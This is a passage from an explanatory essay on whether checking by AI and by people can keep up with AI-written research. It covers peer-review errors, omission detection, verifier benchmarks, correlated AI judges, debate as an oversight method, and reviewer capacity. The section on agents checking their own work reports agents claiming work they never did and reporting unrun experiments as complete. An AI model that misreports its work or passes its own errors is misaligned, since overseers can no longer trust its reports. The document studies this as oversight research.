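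The psychologists averaged over players in the same way. A player who makes half of 100 shots purely at random will, on average, seem to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The players in the study shot an average of 3 points better after three hits, which was therefore evidence for the hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures, the average difference rose to 13 points. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season was 12 percentage points better than the median one.

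The usual checks would not have found this error. Miller and Sanjurjo recalculated the 1985 figures from the raw data and got the same results. Two later studies repeated the method with other players and so repeated the bias. In one, players took only 40 shots each, which makes the bias about 20 percentage points. Referees would probably have made the same mistake, since nearly all the researchers and students Miller and Sanjurjo asked believed the average should be one half.

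Nobody pointed out the error for about three decades, but anyone can confirm the bias in a few minutes by listing the eight sequences. Confirming that it changes the conclusion takes the original data and a computer. One test shuffles each player's hits and misses at random many times and counts how often the shuffled sequences are as streaky as the real one. The bias affects the shuffled and real sequences alike, and this test also found a hot hand. The case fits Christiano's view that people can quickly confirm a flaw once somebody has pointed it out.

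It is a borderline conceptual error. The bias shrinks as each player takes more shots and would disappear with unlimited shots, but testing more players with 100 shots each would not remove it. The correction doesn't prove the fans completely right, because they may still overestimate how hot a player gets.

### What ought to be there

Readers of the 1985 paper could see the faulty measure, but to notice an omission, readers have to know what a complete paper would contain. The seven planted errors that no system found in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the authors' disclosure about preregistration (publishing a plan for a study before running it) and their statement that they had reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried 20 measures and reported only the one that worked. Even if nothing they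 studied had any effect, the chance that at least one of 20 independent measures would reach p < .05 is 64%.

Language models also have difficulty detecting omissions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 0.71, and no model scored above 0.40 on the code. The three models tested on inserted lines instead of deleted ones scored about 0.99 on poems and at least 0.86 on code.

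Fu and colleagues' explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input as it writes each word. A model can attend to the words in an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves none to attend to. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, and two weaker models improved by more. This evidence is indirect, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help any reader.

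Newer models still have the problem. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, gave similar tasks to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. All three found nearly every line inserted into code but were still far from perfect at finding deleted lines.

An ordinary program that compares two files would solve this task instantly. But a referee has only one version of the paper, and what is missing is usually an idea that could have been worded in many ways. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested something closer to a referee's task, using notes of medical consultations. They removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. AI checkers then read the transcript of the consultation and judged the note.

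The checker scored a faulty note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, counting ties as half. For omissions the figure was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or asking the model eight times didn't make the checker usable. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones, so it still missed most of the notes with omissions.

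Listing the facts works because the transcript contains the missing fact. Research papers seldom come with a transcript, although the records that some AI research systems keep could serve as one. Without a transcript, the checker needs a list of what such a paper should report, and a standard list covers only omissions that somebody has anticipated. A checklist for van-loading software, for example, might not mention parcel size.

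People may catch omissions about as often as factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients, and about the same share of the factual errors.

### Reviews of papers with broken reasoning

A conclusion that goes beyond the results should be easier to catch than an omission, since the paper contains both the conclusion and the results. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers catch such conclusions, using nearly 150 AI papers. A language model identified which results supported which conclusions, then edited the paper to break one of those links. An edit to one paper changed the claim that a system beat earlier speech models to a claim that it beat all existing models. An edit to another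 lowered a key score from 0.907 to 0.807, so the score no longer supported the conclusions that relied on it.

The edits did not make the reviews that AI systems wrote significantly more negative or more attentive to whether the research was sound, and they did not significantly lower the scores. But Dycke and Gurevych measured the average change in the reviews and didn't check whether the reviews mentioned the flaw. A reviewer could notice an exaggerated claim and think it too minor to affect the score.

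Newer systems do better on planted flaws, including the faulty arguments in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Real papers seem to be harder. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, and the two best models had a recall of only 38% to 39%, with a precision of 71% to 76%. These are overall scores, so recall on conceptual errors alone could be higher or lower.

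Most of the problems that all four AI agents missed in the Michigan student projects studied by Lee and colleagues concerned interpretation or argument. In one project, students rejected a hypothesis and then drew a positive conclusion from the same p-value. One reviewer questioned how a dataset classified elections as "free and fair", and another noticed that some share prices weren't adjusted for stock splits. A two-for-one split halves the price overnight without costing shareholders anything, but a model fitted to the raw prices would treat it as a crash.

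Being able to run the students' code didn't help the agents ask what a price or an election rating meant. The conditional view predicts this, although Lee and colleagues didn't test agents without the code.

### Two rejected papers

Student projects are much smaller than the research people hope to hand over to AI. In a more ambitious test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then refereed the agents' work.

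The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reasons and drawn conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. They also found the writing unclear and the results of limited interest.

The agents had come up with ideas close to the authors' own. They tested these on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and presented this as a finding. Tests that small could easily have missed a real effect.

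An outsider could have seen much of this, because AI reviewers with no access to the original research raised many of the objections that the authors made later. The agents had instructions to send their drafts to these reviewers. It would have been harder for an outsider to judge whether the abandoned ideas deserved a better test, or whether the results added anything to earlier work. The authors could judge this because they had spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that an ordinary referee with a few hours might not be able to, but they didn't test this.

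The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings instead of redoing the experiments. AI systems could therefore identify faults that an AI system couldn't repair, which somewhat supports the view that checking is easier than producing. But the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. A reviewer could catch every bad paper by rejecting everything, and the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have accepted the authors' versions.

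The authors weren't neutral referees. They knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, although a second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

### When experts disagree

Experts also disagree about faults like these, so a checker that seems to miss one may have judged it differently. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in scores in the NeurIPS experiments with two committees was subjective, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

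If experts disagree this much about particular errors, scoring a checker against one expert's list is unfair. Suppose one expert lists ten conceptual errors in a paper and a second accepts six of them. A checker that reports exactly those six has 60% recall on the first expert's list but 100% on the errors both experts accept.

The NeurIPS figures may overstate how much experts disagree about errors, because two referees can agree that a design is confounded but disagree about whether the paper is still worth publishing. Some disagreement also comes from the lack of a shared standard. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of various medical facts without written criteria, the models agreed hardly more than chance would predict (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.66 with written criteria, though for a different pair of models and a different set of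 facts.

Differences of judgement do not explain all of the gap between models and experts. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) had machine-learning experts label criticisms from NeurIPS reviews by type, validity and objectivity. Language models could predict these labels, but they did worse than the experts at identifying which claim in the paper a criticism disputed, a task that mostly requires careful reading.

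The hot hand is a harder case for this reply because nearly everyone had the same wrong intuition, so there was very little disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues warn that adding reviewers doesn't help when they share a mistake. Miller and Sanjurjo could settle the question because they had reduced it to counting coin flips, but counting can't settle whether a dataset uses the right definition of a free and fair election. Confirming such an error may take longer than finding it, and experts who have read the same paper may never agree that it is an error.

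## Whether AI checkers keep up as the work gets harder

AI checkers are improving quickly, but so are the AIs that produce research. A better producer makes fewer mistakes, and the ones it still makes may be harder to notice. Next year's checkers could therefore find a smaller share of the errors in new papers than today's checkers do.

OpenAI researchers studied this in 2022, when language models were weak enough for people to judge their work in about ten minutes.

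### Judging an answer and pointing out its flaw

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting. They trained the same models to judge whether a summary had a flaw and to write a critique naming it. Leike, a co-author, cites this experiment as early evidence that AI can help people check AI.

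To compare the three skills on one scale, the researchers had a model write two summaries of the same text and then chose one in different ways. The average quality of a single summary measures how well the model generates. If the model chooses which summary to keep, the quality of that summary measures how well the model judges. If a person chooses based on which critique reveals the worse flaw, the quality of the chosen summary measures how well the model points out flaws.

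Choosing summaries by the model's verdicts alone or by its critiques gave better results than choosing at random, so the models could check somewhat better than they could write. Verdicts alone worked better than critiques, by about the same margin for small and large models. The models could often tell that a summary was worse without being able to say what was wrong with it. This matters for supervision because a person can confirm a stated flaw but has to trust a verdict given without an explanation.

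The pattern didn't hold everywhere. Critiques did better than verdicts on addition problems and a reading test, partly because the method discards wrong critiques, but verdicts did better on logic puzzles.

In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (Saunders et al., 2022), people also found it harder to spot flaws in larger models' summaries. They found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the worst models' summaries and more than 30% of the best models'. The larger models were still better at criticising their own summaries, and their critiques improved more with size than their summaries did. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to believe that this trend was fundamental, and it came from a task that people found easy. Even so, when people had written a hard-to-notice flaw into a summary, others found it only 27% of the time without the model's critiques and 45%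 of the time with them.

### Grading olympiad solutions step by step

Competition mathematics is a much harder test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a justification it needed, or relied on an earlier wrong step. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing the grades took another 63, while Gemini took at most 15 minutes to write a solution.

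The annotators judged 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong. Pandit and colleagues then had 29 AI checkers grade the same steps. The table shows seven of them, plus an imaginary checker that approves every step. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Checker | Right steps approved | Wrong steps caught | Steps graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
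| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 13% | 55% |

Weak checkers failed by approving nearly everything. Users of AI reviewers usually complain about false alarms, but this failure is harder to notice because it leaves them nothing to investigate. Models that were better at solving hard mathematics problems also tended to be better checkers. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a checker may need some ability to solve such problems before it can check solutions to them.

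### A checker that approves everything

Pandit and colleagues also directly compared checking with solving. Each of the three producers graded its own solutions, and on nearly every problem it graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had solved correctly. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that checkers may not need to be as powerful as producers.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because a checker that approves every step scores exactly the share of steps that the producer got right. To score higher, a checker only has to catch more wrong steps than it rejects right ones. On the full set of solutions, GPT-4.1 caught 110 wrong steps and rejected 19 right ones, so it scored five percentage points higher than a checker that approves everything, even though it missed 86% of the wrong steps.

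When Davidson and colleagues score a checker on facts, they give it credit only for what it scores above what it would get by approving every answer. If 10% of the proposed answers are wrong, that baseline is 90%.

Verdicts on whole solutions are a better guide to what a supervisor would get. Only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step, so a checker that rejected every solution would be right 79% of the time. GPT-5 judged 92% of the solutions correctly. Of the 46 it approved, 36 (78%) were fully correct, compared with 21% of all solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged only 67% correctly, and 65 of the 106 solutions it approved had at least one wrong step.

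GPT-5 also showed the gap that Saunders and colleagues found in 2022. It rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but correctly identified the first wrong step in only about two thirds of them. For the other third, a person who looked only at the first step it marked wrong would be checking the wrong step.

### Harder problems and stronger producers

Some of the same checkers had already taken ProcessBench, an older test with easier problems and mostly weaker producers. The task was to find the first mistake in a solution. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a checker scores high only if it does well on both sound and flawed solutions. A model built specially for checking mathematics scored 78 on the older test and 37 on the new one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58 to 2.5. Both the problems and the producers changed between the tests, so the scores don't show which change caused the drop.

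The three producers in the newer test can be compared more directly because they solved problems from the same set. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and its mistakes were the easiest to catch for every checker that Pandit and colleagues compared on this point. As a checker, it caught few of the stronger models' mistakes. But strength isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-5 produced the most fully correct solutions but Gemini's mistakes were the hardest to catch. The grading rule may also exaggerate the differences. If a solution goes wrong early, most of its later steps are wrong too, and a checker that spots the first mistake gets credit for all of them.

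Newer checkers are much better than older ones. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the serious issues in MathErrataBench's mathematics preprints. But people presumably wrote most of those preprints, so the result doesn't show how well Astra would check work by a model as strong as itself.

### Facts that a model half knows

Davidson and colleagues' work on invented facts helps explain when a model can check more than it can produce. Their models could judge answers before they could supply them, but with more training on the same facts, most of the models became as good at supplying answers as at judging them.

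The gap between recognising and producing answers reopened when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to produce the original answers, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and settled much higher. So the gap is widest when a model has only partly learned something or partly forgotten it, and checkers don't always have this advantage.

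The researchers also changed some of the facts, replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models then produced only the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. Nothing in the training had indicated that the old answer was now wrong. If the same is true of research findings, an AI checker that has read both a result and its later correction might approve a paper that relies on either.

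OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed similar stages when Davidson and colleagues asked them about real facts from 2002 to 2024. The facts were share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, and people write much more about some of these than others. When little had been written about a fact, the models could neither produce nor recognise it. When more had been written, they could recognise it, and when a lot had been written, they could also produce it. They never fully reached this last stage for lottery numbers. Almost nothing has been written about a new research result, so a checker can't rely on recognising it and has to reason from the evidence. The experiments tested memory, so they provide little evidence of how well models reason this way.

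Tests of recognition can also make checking look easier than it is. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answers to exam questions without seeing the questions. On an exam with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The wrong options must have differed from the right ones in ways the model could detect. Planted errors could also differ in style from the rest of a paper, so a checker could learn to find them without understanding the paper.

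### Nine judges, two votes

Pandit and colleagues tried to improve AI checkers by giving them more time and by combining repeated gradings. Letting gpt-oss-120B think longer raised its score for grading proof steps from 61 to 75 out of 100, and GPT-5 improved too. But when gpt-oss-20B graded quickly up to 16 times, the majority verdict on each step was hardly better than a single grading. The researchers suspect that checking a proof means working through the steps in order, which several hurried readings can't replace. Repeated runs of one model may also make the same mistakes, and a majority vote keeps any mistake that most of the runs share.

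Different models share mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already judged each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their most common answer counted as correct.

A panel of judges is less useful the more its members' errors are correlated. Kohli measures this correlation as φ, which is 0 if judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. A panel of k judges is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 2.5, and no panel of any size could exceed 2.6.

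The nine models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Majority votes by judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best single model beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

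Some of the pairs were ambiguous, so the "errors" may include differences of opinion. Kohli calculated that differences in difficulty between pairs, measured by how much the hundred people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a slightly higher estimate of about 3.5 independent judges for a panel of ten openly available models, even when they all agreed. Using models from different developers, rewording the instructions or repeating the training didn't remove the shared errors.

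None of these panels checked research. Majority voting also discards more of what checkers find than other ways of combining them, because it ignores an error that only one model notices. Pooling the reports keeps that error, which is why different systems together found more of the errors in whole papers than any one of them did, though they also raised more false alarms. Finding an error that every model misses still takes a better checker or a different kind of check.

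### Agents that pass their own work

When a producer checks its own work, the checker has all the same misunderstandings. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents check their own work in open-ended research. Scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to earlier papers and listed the conditions that a good one must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, until it judged the work complete or had been restarted five times.

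None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of whether their claims were trustworthy. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, the numbers contradicted the recorded results in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. The agents failed even though they had the full list of conditions from the start.

The researchers read the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of function at two settings, but its script for running the experiments left out one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check whether every experiment had finished, and took the list of expected experiments from the faulty script. The program reported that 41 of 41 were complete, although four planned experiments had never run. The agent kept trusting that report in later reviews.

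In 34 attempts, agents noticed that they had missed a requirement and could have kept working on it, but they reported the shortfall in the paper or settled for a worse solution. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same behavior in the agents whose papers the original authors rejected. Finding the fault was not the main obstacle in these cases.

GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the trustworthiness check, but it also graded them. Its lead is large, and it may be the best researcher of the nine, but it may also have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. In the olympiad test, Gemini caught its own mistakes less often than it caught other models' mistakes, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's, so those mistakes may just have been harder to see.

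### Questioning a stronger producer

The checkers discussed so far only read the producer's work. A checker can also ask the producer questions, and computer scientists have proved that this can make a weak checker far more powerful.

The earlier example of two graphs whose structures are hard to tell apart shows how. Suppose a powerful producer claims that they differ. The checker secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels at random, and asks the producer which graph it came from. If the structures differ, the producer can always tell, but if they are the same, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, and the producer can only guess. After 20 rounds, a producer making a false claim has less than one chance in a million of having guessed right every time. The checker does nothing harder than shuffling, and can become convinced that the graphs differ without learning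 how.

In an interactive proof, a quick checker tests an answer by asking the prover random questions. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that such a checker can verify the answer to any problem a computer could solve, however long it took, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems such a checker can verify and PSPACE is the class a computer can solve within that memory limit. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a quick checker can verify just by reading them, so asking questions probably lets a checker verify far more.

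In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version for AI, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Suppose one system claims that 1,024 measurements add up to 51,300, and its opponent disagrees. The first system must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to 51,300. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is also wrong, and the opponent picks it. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds one measurement is left, and the judge looks it up. The judge has done ten additions and one lookup, instead of the 1,023 additions needed to add up the whole list. If the original total was right, the first system can win by answering truthfully every time.

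Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides of a debate play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. But research doesn't always divide into parts that are easier to judge. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. That raises hard economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change, and these are no easier to judge than the original question.

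### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the measurement example, the opponent always knows which half is wrong. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described cases where it doesn't, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a system claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, which means that no whole number from 2 up to its square root divides it. In fact the number is the product of two 300-digit primes. The system splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One half does, but to know which, the opponent would have to find the smaller prime, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time, so it can only guess. If it guesses wrong, the argument moves to a range that contains no divisor, and the system wins with a false claim. To reach the flaw by halving, the opponent would have to guess right about 1,000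 times in a row.

The opponent could refute this claim by asking the judge to run a quick standard test that shows a number isn't prime without finding its divisors. Most research claims have no such test. The opponent may have good reason to think that a long argument is wrong and still be unable to say which step fails, when each step looks convincing on its own. The judge can't side with an opponent who only says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because then every long argument would lose, including the sound ones.

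Debate therefore needs opponents that can locate errors as well as suspect them, and AI checkers have been worse at locating them. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed olympiad solutions, but in a debate it would have pointed the judge to the right step in only about two thirds of them.

Saunders and colleagues tested a very simple form of debate in 2022. They took pairs of summaries, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw. The model wrote critiques of both, and the researchers used a score for how valid each critique seemed to choose which summary to trust. This method picked the honest summary less often than the model's direct verdict did, no matter how many critiques it could choose from. The researchers point out that the score may have favoured nitpicking over serious objections. They also expect debate to help most with work that people can't judge directly, whereas people can judge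 short summaries directly.

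## Whether checking keeps up with the volume of research

Even a checker who finds most errors will fall behind if papers arrive too fast. According to Ma, checking keeps up only if the effort needed to check a paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the total effort researchers can put into checking. If output grows by a factor of k and the hours available for checking stay the same, the average time available per paper falls to 1/k of what it was.

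Suppose a field's referees spend a total of 12 hours on each paper, which is Leike's estimate for NeurIPS. If the number of papers triples and the referees work no longer, they have four hours per paper, or one hour for each of four referees. They could also keep spending 12 hours per paper and leave two thirds of the papers unread.

### More papers, the same referees

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) found that the preprint server arXiv received 230,322 papers in the first eight months of 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites publishers' reports that journal submissions rose in 2025 by about 20% at Elsevier and by more than 30% at Springer Nature. The number of scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

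Growth in the number of papers is less of a problem if it comes from new researchers, because they can referee too. Judging from Nee and colleagues' figures for mathematics, the number of listed papers rose by 33.5%, while the number of authors rose by about 17%. Roughly half of the growth therefore seems to have come from people writing more papers each, which gives referees more work without adding to their number. The share of authors who posted at least five papers in eight months also rose, from 2.45% to 3.80%. The study can't show that AI caused the increase, though the timing is consistent with that.

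Editors already have trouble finding referees. Achim cites data from a major submission system in which review invitations more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% to 22%. Editors therefore had to send about twice as many invitations to get about the same number of reviews.

AI systems can produce papers much faster than this. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. At 12 hours per paper, refereeing those 100 papers would take 1,200 hours, so keeping up with the second system would require about 22 full-time referees. They could probably reject many of the papers quickly, because papers by such systems don't yet consistently meet the standards of leading conferences and journals. But the survey also warns that fluent writing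 can hide unsupported claims, and such papers take longer to reject.

### The cost of confirming

An AI checker searches for errors far faster than a referee, but someone still has to decide which of its findings are right. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 a paper and returned about 51 findings on each. At ten minutes per finding, a person would need about 8.5 hours to check them all, which is most of the 12 hours that referees now spend on a NeurIPS paper.

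The ten minutes is an assumption, and the precision is unknown. The table varies both.

| Minutes per finding | Hours per paper | Minutes per real error, 20% precision | 50% precision | 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 25 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 50 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 25.6 | 150 | 60 | 37.5 |

If the person's time is worth $50 an hour, 8.5 hours costs about $427, more than 1,400 times the 30 cents it costs to run the model.

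Counting people's time also removes the large cost difference between the checkers. The commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 a paper, or nearly $9 for each planted error it caught, compared with 4 cents for GPT-5.5. But Refine.ink returned only about 30 findings per paper. If a person takes ten minutes to check each finding and is paid $50 an hour, the total comes to about $53 per planted error for Refine.ink and $60 for GPT-5.5. Both figures overstate the cost per real error, because some of the other findings were probably real flaws too.

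Checkers that make fewer reports and are right more often save the most time. Bianchi and colleagues' system reported fewer than five possible errors per paper, and people confirmed most of them. At ten minutes per report, a reader would need about 47 minutes to check a paper's reports. The system filters out doubtful reports, which probably discards some real errors.

Authors could also go through the findings before they submit. They know the paper, so they may need two minutes where a referee needs ten. But they have a reason to dismiss criticism, and in Nguyen and colleagues' data some comments that users voted down were correct.

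### How cheap papers could reduce checking

This section has so far treated the hours available for checking as fixed. Achim, at the University of York, argues that making research easier to produce could reduce both the hours referees offer and what each hour achieves. He bases this on a mathematical model of peer review with three kinds of participant.

Researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. A paper with more scope takes more work to produce and more time to check. The editor decides how closely referees examine papers of each scope. Researchers benefit when a review establishes their claims. Referees volunteer more time when an average hour of refereeing establishes more knowledge.

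Scope is a useful signal as long as it takes a lot of work to produce. Suppose a weak researcher would gain the equivalent of 30 hours' work if the editor treated her paper like a strong one, but giving it enough scope to qualify would take 40 extra hours. She submits a modest paper, and the editor can tell it from the ambitious ones. If AI cuts the extra time to 20 hours, she imitates a strong paper, and the editor can no longer use scope to tell weak researchers from strong ones.

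The editor can restore the deterrent by asking strong researchers for twice as much extra scope, which again takes an imitator 40 hours to produce. But referees have to check the extra material, and they work no faster than before. If production time falls to a tenth, the editor has to ask for ten times as much. Achim proves that keeping a fixed difference in treatment eventually takes more refereeing time than any budget allows.

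The editor can also discourage imitation by scrutinizing strong papers less and weak papers more, but this moves referees' hours away from the papers where checking would establish the most. Achim shows that once papers take little enough effort to produce, making them even easier to produce never increases the knowledge gained from the same refereeing hours, even with the best mix of these responses. Under some conditions, that knowledge steadily declines.

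Referees then notice that their hours achieve less, and offer fewer of them. Suppose 10% more refereeing time would establish 5% more knowledge, and the burden of an extra hour rises in proportion to the hours a referee already gives. The reduction in hours would then turn a 3% drop in the knowledge established into a 4% drop.

### What the result depends on

The number of researchers in the model is fixed, so making research easier to produce changes only what weak researchers submit. The loss would therefore occur even without a surge in submissions, which would be a separate problem.

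The result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the editor can't see quality. If the editor could, making papers easier to produce would never reduce the knowledge that referees establish, and might increase it. The model also assumes that AI makes papers easier to produce but not to check, that referees care about the average value of their work, and that they decide how much time to offer before they know which papers they will get.

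The decline can also stop. If telling strong researchers from weak ones takes too much effort, the editor may treat them all alike, and making papers even easier to produce then does no further harm. Society as a whole may not be worse off even while less knowledge is established, because researchers spend less effort producing papers.

The model has no threshold for how easy production must become before the decline begins, so it can't show whether journals have reached that point. Some evidence suggests that the signal is weakening. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that more sophisticated writing was associated with better publication prospects for manuscripts written by people, but worse prospects for those written with a language model's help.

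Achim proposes, among other remedies, a submission fee that rises with a paper's scope, which would deter imitation however easy papers become to produce. Only 22.6% of 500 economics journals charge a submission fee, and fees are typically flat. A flat fee may discourage people from submitting, but it doesn't discourage imitation because it is the same for modest and ambitious papers.

### Scientists checking their own AI

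Researchers who use AI have to check its output before anyone else sees it. Achim reports that in a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), 46% of scientists who say AI saves them time spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. So for most of these scientists, checking takes less time than AI saves, but the survey doesn't show whether they check enough.

The 251 scientists in OpenAI's own survey reported finishing research tasks nearly twice as fast with ChatGPT, but about 45% had to spend time checking or correcting its answers, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, the scientists had signed up for free access to it, and OpenAI's report has not been peer-reviewed.

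Much of this checking is light. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified scientists' descriptions of how they check AI-written code. Scientists ran the code to see whether it worked in 53% of the descriptions and read it in only 19%. Running the code would not have revealed the immunity bug in the Michigan epidemic model.

Skipping checks can also make AI look more productive than it is. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer received an exaggerated account of the drafting AI's reliability. The reviewer finished sooner and let wrong figures through to the client.

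### A company that doubled its output

Software companies record who reviewed what, and these records show what happens to checking when output rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews.

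By April 2026 the average developer at the company was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI may not explain all of that increase, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that it raised output per developer to 1.46 times its earlier level. The company also had more developers, so the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

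| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with no human review rose from 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers. Each reviewer was therefore commenting on about as many pull requests as before, and most of the extra ones they reviewed were approved without comment. This is close to what the capacity condition predicts when people's attention is fixed.

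He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss many kinds of defect. A company also usually learns within weeks if its product breaks, but errors in research can go unnoticed much longer. For example, nobody corrected the hot-hand study for three decades.

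Public software projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use. Reviewers with too much to read may be giving all code less attention.

### Conferences and journals

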